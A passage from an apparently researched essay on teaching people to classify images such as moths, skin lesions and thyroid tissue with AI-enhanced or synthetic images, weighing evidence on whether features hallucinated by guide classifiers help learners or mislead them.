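The gains over labelled images alone were statistically significant for DIFFusion (p = 0.016 for black holes and 0.004 for butterflies) but not for the competing method (p = 0.811 and 0.897). Each group had only ten people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The published averages and standard deviations imply 95% intervals of roughly 2 to 22 percentage points for black holes and 10 to 43 for butterflies.

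The group that saw the competing method's videos also watched real images change into altered ones, for just as long, but learned no more than the control group. DIFFusion's benefit must therefore have depended on what its edits showed, not just on watching videos.

This also casts doubt on how Chiquier and colleagues screened the edits. The only criterion they give is that the altered image had to flip their classifiers' answer. If both sets of videos passed that test and only one helped, flipping a classifier is a poor sign that an edit will teach people anything. Flipping a classifier also can't establish that an added feature is correct.

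If participants had learned a misleading feature, the final test might not have revealed it either. The butterfly photographs came from iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife pictures. If its Viceroys tended to sit on different plants from its Monarchs, someone who had learned to tell them apart by the plants would also do well on other photographs from the collection. Chiquier and colleagues also do not make clear whether the 50 test images were new to the participants.

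Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that a hallucinated feature can be part of successful teaching. People watched a line appear on a Monarch's wing, and their group became much better at recognising the two species. They also had images of real Viceroys in the folder, so the video may only have shown them where to look. And they could see which picture was the original, whereas the novices in L-WISE saw enhanced images without the originals beside them.

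### Synthetic tissue checked by a pathologist

Dolezal, Wolk and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning generates synthetic cancer histology for explainability and education*, taught with fully synthetic microscope images. Their generator is a network trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Its inputs are a seed, a list of random numbers that sets the general layout, and a category label. Using the same seed with two labels produces two images with similar layouts but different kinds of tissue. Because these images have no source image, a feature can be judged accurate or inaccurate only for the tissue category.

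The two categories were papillary thyroid carcinoma, which is a cancer, and NIFTP, a thyroid growth that carries little risk. Even experienced pathologists struggle to tell them apart. The researchers made pairs of images from 1,000 seeds and kept the 412 pairs in which a classifier confidently assigned both images to the intended categories. A specialist pathologist then reviewed these pairs, found that the vast majority showed known differences, and helped narrow them down to 46 for teaching.

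The pathologist's review mattered because some misleading pairs passed the classifier's check. In a similar set of lung cancer images, some pairs contained no tumour and differed in the amount of dead tissue. Some images of one cancer type had an orange tint, which may have come from the way laboratories stained the training slides. In one thyroid pair, changing the label turned a cyst into what looked like a tear in the tissue. A learner could have mistaken the tint or the tear for a diagnostic sign.

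Six pathology residents took a test on real images after a standard lecture on thyroid tumours. They then spent an hour with the synthetic pairs, including videos of one category changing into the other, and took a second test on real images from different patients. Their accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.0% (p = 0.021 in a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement). Dolezal and colleagues acknowledge that, without a control group that did not see the synthetic images, the study could not show whether those images helped or the residents improved just from seeing the material again.

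The choice of test images makes it even harder to tell whether the residents had picked up false signs, because the researchers built the test from small image tiles that their classifier had labelled correctly. If the classifier relied on a false sign, and the synthetic pictures taught residents to rely on it too, the test would have left out most of the real tissue on which that sign gave the wrong answer. The test slides did come from a University of Chicago collection, while the generator had learned from a different one, so a quirk of staining was less likely to help on both.

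Residents improved more on tiles the classifier had labelled confidently (from 74.3% to 83.0%) than on the others (from 70.8% to 75.0%, a gain that was not significant). They may have learned to use the same features as the classifier, or the confidently labelled tiles may have been clearer examples.

### When exaggeration helps and when it doesn't

It is hard to know exactly what a learner has picked up from photographs. Pashler and Mozer (2012), in *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?*, avoided this problem by using tones, lines and cartoon demons, whose features they controlled fully. They studied fading, which starts with an exaggerated difference and reduces it as training goes on, as L-WISE does with its pixel budget.

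In most of the experiments, the difference narrowed after three correct answers in a row and widened after a mistake. A control group trained on the small, final difference throughout. Both groups then took a test with that difference and no feedback.

Horn height was usually the only feature that separated "Old World" from "New World" demons. Eye size, head lightness and the presence of a nose varied at random. The table gives test accuracy for six of the seven experiments; guessing would give 50%.

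| What learners had to judge | Fading | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a tone | 67.8% | 66.1% |
| Length of a line, with the difference reduced on a fixed schedule | 75.8% | 74.9% |
| Demons with slightly different horns | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| Demons with more clearly different horns | 97.8% | 67.1% |
| Demons with slightly different horns, after a hint about horn height | 69.5% | 75.1% |
| Demons with more or less saturated colour, amid varying hue and brightness | 60.9% | 51.0% |

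Fading made no significant difference in the line-length experiments, where people already knew what to judge. It helped greatly when they had to discover that horn height mattered, but the benefit disappeared when a message halfway through training told everyone to look at the horns.

Pashler and Mozer's favoured explanation is that people keep a rough, error-prone record of how each feature goes with the category. Suppose the average horn heights of the two types each lie a distance *d* from their midpoint, and errors of perception or memory have a standard deviation *s*. The correlation that a learner could notice is then

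$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + s^2}}$$

In the third experiment in the table, the test horns were about 96 or 104 pixels high, so *d* was 4. If errors in judging height were typically 10 pixels (an invented figure), the correlation would be 0.37. Over the first 20 demons, an irrelevant feature such as eye size would often reach about 0.2 by chance, so horn height would hardly stand out. Exaggerating the heights to 80 and 120 would raise the correlation to 0.89, making it hard to miss. Exaggeration would not help someone who measured every horn perfectly, because *s* would be zero and the correlation would be 1 either way.

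Moths and skin lesions are much more like demons than tones. They vary in many ways at once, and nobody told the novices in L-WISE which features to use. Pashler and Mozer's results therefore support Talbot and colleagues' suggestion that enhancement draws attention to real signs. The results also suggest a safer alternative for features that have names, since telling people to look for the dot in the middle of the wing might achieve much the same as enlarging it.

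Many useful features don't have names. Pashler and Mozer thought this was probably true in fields such as dermatology and birdwatching, and they wondered whether anyone could make exaggerated examples without knowing what to exaggerate. A guide model makes this possible, but nobody decides in advance which features it will change.

In the colour experiment, the fading group's score fell from 68.2% in the first 40 test trials to 57.1% in the last 40. The L-WISE test was only as long as those first 40 trials, so it could have missed a similar decline.

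#### Adding a cue instead of exaggerating one

Pashler and Mozer contrast their method with a form of fading that adds a cue unrelated to the real difference. For example, to teach two similar letters, a teacher could print one in red and the other in green, then slowly remove the colour. Such a cue is probably the closest parallel to a hallucinated feature that isn't a real sign of the category.

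This teaching method has sometimes worked with animals. But Pashler and Mozer cite a 1995 experiment by Ploog and Williams in which pigeons taught this way learned less well than pigeons that learned by trial and error. Exaggerating the real difference did help. The pigeons had to distinguish lights that flickered with dark gaps of 110 and 88 milliseconds, and they learned much faster when the longer gap started at 1,770 milliseconds.

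Psychologists use the term "blocking" when a cue that already predicts the answer hinders learning about another cue. For example, a learner who can answer from the colour has little reason to study the shape. A false feature in enhanced images could have the same effect if it appeared in nearly every picture of a category. A stray dot in a few moth pictures would predict the answer much less reliably and would probably block very little learning.

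### Training on unusually clear examples

A set of training images can be unrepresentative even if every image in it is real. In *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, Hornsby and Love (2014) taught people to classify mammograms as normal or tumorous. One group trained only on images that an earlier study had found relatively unambiguous, and a control group trained on a representative range. On a varied test, the first group was more accurate overall but had trouble with images very unlike those it had trained on.

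Hornsby and Love explain the benefit by proposing that people judge a new case by recalling a few similar ones. Suppose a new mammogram resembles ten remembered ones, eight with tumours and two without, and that 80% of such mammograms show tumours. Someone who recalls one case at random will answer "tumour" 80% of the time and be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If training had left out the two normal cases, that person would always answer "tumour" and be right 80% of the time. Training on a misleadingly tidy set of cases can therefore improve decisions about ambiguous images, but it does not help with an image that resembles none of those cases.

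The L-WISE pilot with stronger enhancement may have failed partly because participants remembered images too unlike real lesions to help them much on the test. The later schedule would have given them more natural examples to recall.

### From categories to particular photographs

Unnatural images can help people judge natural ones. The evidence for exaggerating features is strongest when learners don't yet know which feature matters. The evidence for adding features is much weaker and comes mainly from small groups in the DIFFusion study, who saw the features appear and could compare the altered image with the original.

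None of these experiments tested what people believed about a particular source image. Someone could label all 50 butterflies correctly and still remember one of the altered Monarchs as a real butterfly with a line across its wing.

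## Whether hallucinated features teach something false

Talbot and colleagues left open whether hallucinated features mislead learners or teach them something useful, and did not argue for either view in detail. The case for harm depends on four claims:

1. The training images contain hallucinated features.
2. Learners take these features as signs of the category.
3. The features are false of the category, or the images show them too often or too strongly.
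4. Learners look for the features in real images and make mistakes because of it.

A learner is harmed this way only if all four conditions are true, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Whether learners pick the features up

Nobody has counted the hallucinated features in a set of enhanced teaching images. They have appeared in altered images of prostate tissue and retinas, so they probably occur elsewhere too. If a visible new feature requires a perturbation budget of at least 4, which is a guess, then only the first two training blocks of the L-WISE schedule could contain any. Those blocks hold 32 of the 128 training images, or eight per category in the moth and skin tasks.

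Eight might be enough, because the procedure adds whatever raises the logit of the correct category. Similar features should therefore keep appearing in pictures of that category and seldom in the others, which is the pattern a learner looks for. The random smears of a poor image generator would appear in every category, so a learner would be much less likely to mistake them for a sign of one.

Viewers' prior knowledge also matters. Someone who sees two antelopes in a photograph is unlikely to conclude that antelopes always come in pairs. But the novices who learned four moth species under made-up names had no such knowledge, and an extra wing spot would have looked as believable to them as a real one. They answered correctly more often when the enhancement was stronger, so they were using something that it had strengthened or added, but we can't tell from their answers which it was.

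### When the guide model has the category wrong

A guide model can rely on spurious cues to recognize a category. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein revealed some of these cues by using a diffusion model to edit photographs, raising or lowering the activity of single units inside an ImageNet classifier while keeping the animal nearly the same. For one picture of a fiddler crab, raising a unit's activity added sand and increased the classifier's confidence from 93% to 99%. Lowering it removed the sand, and confidence fell to 4% with the crab still in view. Similarly, removing dry grass from a picture of a prairie chicken cut confidence from 87% to 1%.

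Augustin and colleagues also altered photographs of a fireboat and an alligator to strengthen a pattern of activity linked to "great white shark". The surface of the water changed, and the classifier labelled both images "great white shark", although no part of a shark appeared.

An enhancement guided by such a classifier might add sand around a fiddler crab. The learner would learn something true about where these crabs live, but sand would be a poor cue for recognising one anywhere else.

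In skin images, surgical ink can be the misleading feature. *DISSECT* (2021) trained a classifier on images in which surgical markings were more common with melanomas than with harmless lesions. It then altered images of harmless lesions so that the classifier would label them melanomas, and the alterations showed that the classifier relied partly on the markings. Surgical markings also affect classifiers outside the laboratory. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, cite a certified melanoma classifier that correctly cleared 84.1% of harmless lesions, but only 45.8% when there were surgical markings. An ink line in an enhanced image of a melanoma would be a hallucinated feature that is false of the disease, but most people would recognise it as ink and ignore it.

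A change of tint is easier to mistake for part of the disease. *From What to How* (2025) studied a melanoma classifier that treated a red or pink hue as evidence against melanoma. Manipulating the red colouring of the test images lowered the classifier's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, looked for such cues in five skin classifiers, two of them distributed as smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained a generator to make pairs of similar images, one that the classifier classified as benign and one as malignant. Two dermatologists, who did not know which was which, noted the differences. They most often noted darker pigmentation of the lesion, a sign that doctors also use. But the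 pairs also differed in the hair, brown spots, texture and pinkness of the surrounding skin.

To check the last of these, DeGrave and colleagues changed the colour balance of 20,260 photographs. One classifier rated pinker images as more benign, while another rated them as more malignant. If used as guide models, they would therefore tend to change the tint of melanomas in opposite directions, and at most one of those changes could show viewers a real sign of melanoma. DeGrave and colleagues think neither would, because differences in colour balance probably come from how people took or processed the photographs.

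#### Real signs with the wrong emphasis

A guide model can also rely on real signs but weight them differently from doctors. Rahman and colleagues come closest to showing what this would mean for L-WISE, because some of their classifiers were trained on HAM10000, the magnified skin photographs that Talbot and colleagues used. Rahman's team built an image generator with a control for each of seven signs on a melanoma checklist. Turning up the pigmentation control raised the melanoma logit of all six HAM10000 classifiers, by 4.0 on average, while turning up the blood vessel control lowered it by about 1.1.

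The checklist ranks these signs in the opposite order. An atypical pattern of vessels is a major sign of melanoma, while irregular blotches of pigment are a minor one. A guide model like these classifiers might therefore exaggerate the minor sign by darkening a melanoma's pigment and suppress the major one by fading its vessels.

The controls were imprecise, however. According to a separate network that Rahman and colleagues used as a check, the pigmentation control changed another sign, a blue-white veil over the lesion, more than it changed pigmentation. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels, which could not have learned anything about melanoma, also responded to the pigmentation control, though about a quarter as strongly. No expert checked whether the generated vessels and pigment had the atypical forms that the checklist describes.

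#### What adversarial training changes

None of these classifiers was the L-WISE guide model, which had adversarial training. In theory, that training could make the problem worse. Suppose a program predicts a number *y* with a weighted sum *w* · *x*. A perturbation of ℓ2 norm up to ε can increase its error to

$$|y - w\cdot x| + \varepsilon\,\|w\|_2$$

so adversarial training favours weights with a small norm. If a real sign and a spurious cue have the same size and always occur together in the training data, this training splits the weight evenly between them, as it would for two identical pixels. Half of the prediction then depends on the spurious cue.

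Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found this effect in linear regression on artificial data. It depends on how the training measures perturbations. If the limit applies to each value separately, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, and splitting the weight has no advantage because the sum stays the same. Moayeri and colleagues found that reliance on the spurious cue then grew only if the cue was larger in scale than the real sign. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) found that this kind of training can reduce reliance on spurious cues when the data are only moderately biased. The L-WISE guide models were trained with an ℓ2 limit, so the less favourable result is the relevant one for them, to the extent that results for linear regression apply to deep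 networks.

Robust training can also make a classifier less sensitive to texture. Augustin and colleagues generated images that a robust vision transformer recognised and a standard one didn't. Cabbages, koalas and bears kept their shapes but got smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, and the robust network still recognised them with 76% to 92% confidence. Some of the smoothness must come from requiring the standard network to fail, but the robust network's score evidently did little to preserve texture. This is a drawback in a guide model for teaching people to read skin or tissue.

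### Uniform moles and false frequencies

Talbot and colleagues similarly noticed that, at high budgets, their enhanced pictures of ordinary moles all tended to look like smooth, uniform blobs. This makes a very clear contrast with melanomas, which are usually asymmetric with irregular borders. It also hides much of the variety among real moles, and a learner who expects every mole to be smooth may be alarmed by a harmless one that isn't.

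Some moles are smooth and uniform, but the pictures are misleading about how many are. Similarly, only male impalas have horns, so a set of enhanced photographs in which every impala had horns would show a real feature of the species but make it seem more common than it is.

Spurious cues can work the same way. Bender and colleagues describe classifiers trained to recognise blond hair from celebrity photographs that include few blond men. The classifiers learn to use female appearance as a cue for blond hair. An altered image of a blond woman shows nothing impossible, but a set of such images would suggest that blond men hardly exist.

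The table compares a real sign shown too often with a feature that isn't a sign. All the frequencies are invented, and the table assumes equal numbers of melanomas and moles.

| | Several colours (a real sign) | Pink tint (not a sign) |
|---|---|---|
| Real melanomas and moles that have it | 40% and 10% | 20% and 20% |
| Enhanced melanomas and moles that have it | 90% and 2% | 90% and 2% |
| Chance of melanoma if present: true, learned | 80%, 98% | 50%, 98% |
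| Chance of melanoma if absent: true, learned | 40%, 9% | 50%, 9% |
| Accuracy on real lesions from this feature alone | 65% | 50% |

A learner who saw only the enhanced images would trust both features equally. A test on real lesions would show that the pink tint is no help, because anyone relying on it would do no better than guessing. The same test would not show that the learner was wrong about how often several colours appear, because someone who knew the true frequencies would give the same answers, "melanoma" when the sign was present and "mole" when it was absent, and would also get 65%.

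The false frequency matters when someone has to act on the risk. Suppose a doctor removes any lesion with more than a 20% chance of being a melanoma. Lesions without several colours have a 40% chance in this example, so the doctor should remove them. A doctor who had learned from the enhanced images would put the chance at 9% and leave them, missing 60% of all melanomas. Seeing one unaltered image for every three enhanced ones would raise the learned figure only to 19%.

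### Skin tone

Most of the photographs in HAM10000 show pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues feared that enhancement would make melanomas look more like those on pale skin. They think the imbalance in the photographs probably arose because melanoma is less common among people with darker skin. But melanoma also tends to look different on darker skin, and doctors' unfamiliarity with that appearance contributes to late diagnosis and more deaths.

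The procedure would lighten skin only if the guide model had learned that paleness distinguished melanoma from the other lesions. An imbalance in the collection would not be enough, because the objective in the learning tasks did not reward anything that moles and melanomas had in common, such as pale skin around them. *CAMEO* (2026), on bias in skin classifiers, describes how a model could learn such a distinction. When one diagnosis appears more often on lighter skin than the others do, the classifier learns to use the surrounding skin tone as evidence.

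The limited evidence suggests that melanoma classifiers tend to rate darker images as more likely to be melanoma. In the unmagnified photographs that DeGrave and colleagues examined, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference between the paired images, and it consistently appeared in the malignant version. The effect was most prominent in a classifier trained only on light skin. In some pairs the darkening was limited to shadows or the edge of the lesion, so it wasn't always a change in skin tone. Rahman and colleagues also found that darker generated images raised the melanoma logit.

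Enhancement might therefore make the skin in melanoma images darker than the patient's. Talbot and colleagues feared the opposite, but darker skin would be no better as a sign of melanoma. Nobody has reported measuring skin tone in the L-WISE images, though comparing each one with its source image would be simple.

The bias could also reach learners without any change in the surrounding skin. A guide model trained on few images of melanoma on dark skin will strengthen the signs typical on pale skin, and learners will get very good at looking for those. Unaltered photographs from the same collection would leave learners with the same gap. Choosing images by their logits would too, as Talbot and colleagues point out, because the highest logits may belong to a narrow range of cases.

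Other sources of images have similar gaps. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reports that Fitzpatrick17k, a collection labelled by skin type, has 7,755 images of the two lightest types and 2,168 of the two darkest. A 2025 study, covered in Patient Care Online's *AI-generated dermatologic images show poor diagnostic accuracy, underrepresent skin of color*, also found too little diversity of skin tone in AI-generated images.

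### What an average gain can hide

People trained on enhanced images did better on unaltered ones than the control group, with higher recall and precision in every category. This is the best evidence against the case for harm. Their "melanoma" answers were correct slightly more often than the control group's. If they had come to expect every mole to be smooth, they should have mistaken more irregular moles for melanomas, making those answers correct less often.

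But the test images came from the same collections as the guide models' training images. If moles in HAM10000's training images tend to have a pinker tint than melanomas, the same is probably true of its test images, and a learner who had picked up on the tint would score higher because of it. That learner would start making mistakes in a clinic with a different camera. DeGrave and colleagues found that all five of their classifiers did poorly on the one collection that none of them had trained on, which had more varied skin tones and rarer diseases. Nobody has given people trained with L-WISE a comparable test.

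Average scores also change little when accuracy on a rare type changes. Each person in the skin task saw ten melanomas in the test, so if a rare type made up 5% of melanomas, a group of 30 people would have judged it about 15 times. If their accuracy on it fell from 40% to 10%, the group's recall for melanoma would drop by only 1.5 percentage points, which a modest gain on the common types would more than offset. Even analyzing those 15 answers separately would leave a margin of error of about 25 points.

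Evidence about atypical cases in general is mixed. Hornsby and Love's volunteers trained on clear mammograms and had trouble with ones very unlike them. Talbot's enhanced feedback helped most with the harder prostate images, but he had designed it to avoid hallucinations.

The scores would not show over-confidence. The L-WISE participants picked a category on each trial, and Talbot and colleagues analysed accuracy and time but reported no confidence ratings. The doctor in the invented example would have passed this kind of test with the same score as a doctor who knew the true risks.

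### The case for useful hallucinations

Someone learning to recognise a moth species doesn't need an accurate record of one particular moth. A field guide painting can be more useful than a photograph because it shows all the markings at once, even if it doesn't match any moth that ever lived. An enhanced image might do the same. If a typical photograph clearly shows two of a species' four markings and enhancement adds the other two, the learner sees each marking twice as often.

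This works only if the markings are right. An artist who paints a moth for a field guide knows the species, but a guide model has learned only which properties go with a label. The model might also combine features that never occur together, such as the markings of the male and the female.

One way to check is to test whether other classifiers respond to the same changes. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026) altered images of bowel tumours to make them appear to have or lack a particular genetic trait. The predictions of three other classifiers, each built on a different network, shifted in the intended direction, so the changes were not specific to the model that guided them. But all three were trained on the same collection of tumours, so they may rely on patterns peculiar to that collection.

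The weakest step in the argument is attributing what people learned to hallucinated features. Exaggerated signs, fewer distractions or easier early trials could each explain the benefit. People also learned well from easier, unaltered photographs, and single-step enhancement helped too. Hallucinated features could still be useful, but they aren't needed to explain any of these results.

The same problem affects the case for harm. Its nearest example is the failed pilot, which exaggerated features could explain without any hallucinated ones.

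A fairer test would use source images that lack the sign. Researchers could take photographs of moths whose wing spots had worn away, add the spots for one group of learners and leave the wings bare for another. Exaggeration could not explain any difference between the groups, because the original images would have no spots to exaggerate. Researchers would later test both groups on moths with intact spots and a few that had lost them, to show whether the first group had learned to rely too heavily on spots.

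### Learning a category and reading a record

The defence of useful hallucinations does not apply when someone reads an image as a record. A hallucinated tumour in a patient's scan is an error even if it accurately shows what such tumours look like, and that accuracy makes the error worse because a typical-looking tumour is easier to believe. A realistic hallucinated antelope would likewise mislead an ecologist counting antelopes in photographs.

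| Change to the image | Effect on someone learning the category | Effect on someone reading the record |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a typical feature | May help, if it doesn't appear too often | A false finding that is easy to believe |
| Adds a feature that isn't a sign of the category | A false rule, if it appears regularly | A false finding, though it may look odd |
| Exaggerates a real feature | Draws attention to it, but may give a wrong idea of its usual strength | The wrong size or severity |
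| Fades another object in the scene | Usually harmless, and may remove a distraction | A missed finding |

The table doesn't show how many cases each mistake affects. A false feature in one patient's scan can seriously harm that patient. A false rule usually does less harm in any one case, but the person who learned it may apply it to every lesion they examine for years.

Some proposed uses fall between teaching and record-keeping. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest altering a photograph of a diabetic patient's own retina to show how good or poor blood sugar control might affect it, which they think could motivate patients to follow their treatment. Such a picture would teach the patient what the disease looks like, but it would also appear to predict where damage will occur in that eye. An image generator that has learned how diseased retinas differ from healthy ones has no information about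 where the next bleed will be, so it invents the position.

*When expertise fails* (2026), a study of whether dermatologists can recognise computer-generated skin images, describes a similar gap across medicine. It cites a review which found that methods for generating medical images often leave out information about the individual patient. The field also lacks standard tests of whether such images are biologically correct as well as convincing. If the altered retinal photograph went into a patient's file without a label, the next doctor might treat bleeding that never occurred. Doctors could reduce this risk by keeping the original photograph beside the altered one and labelling both.
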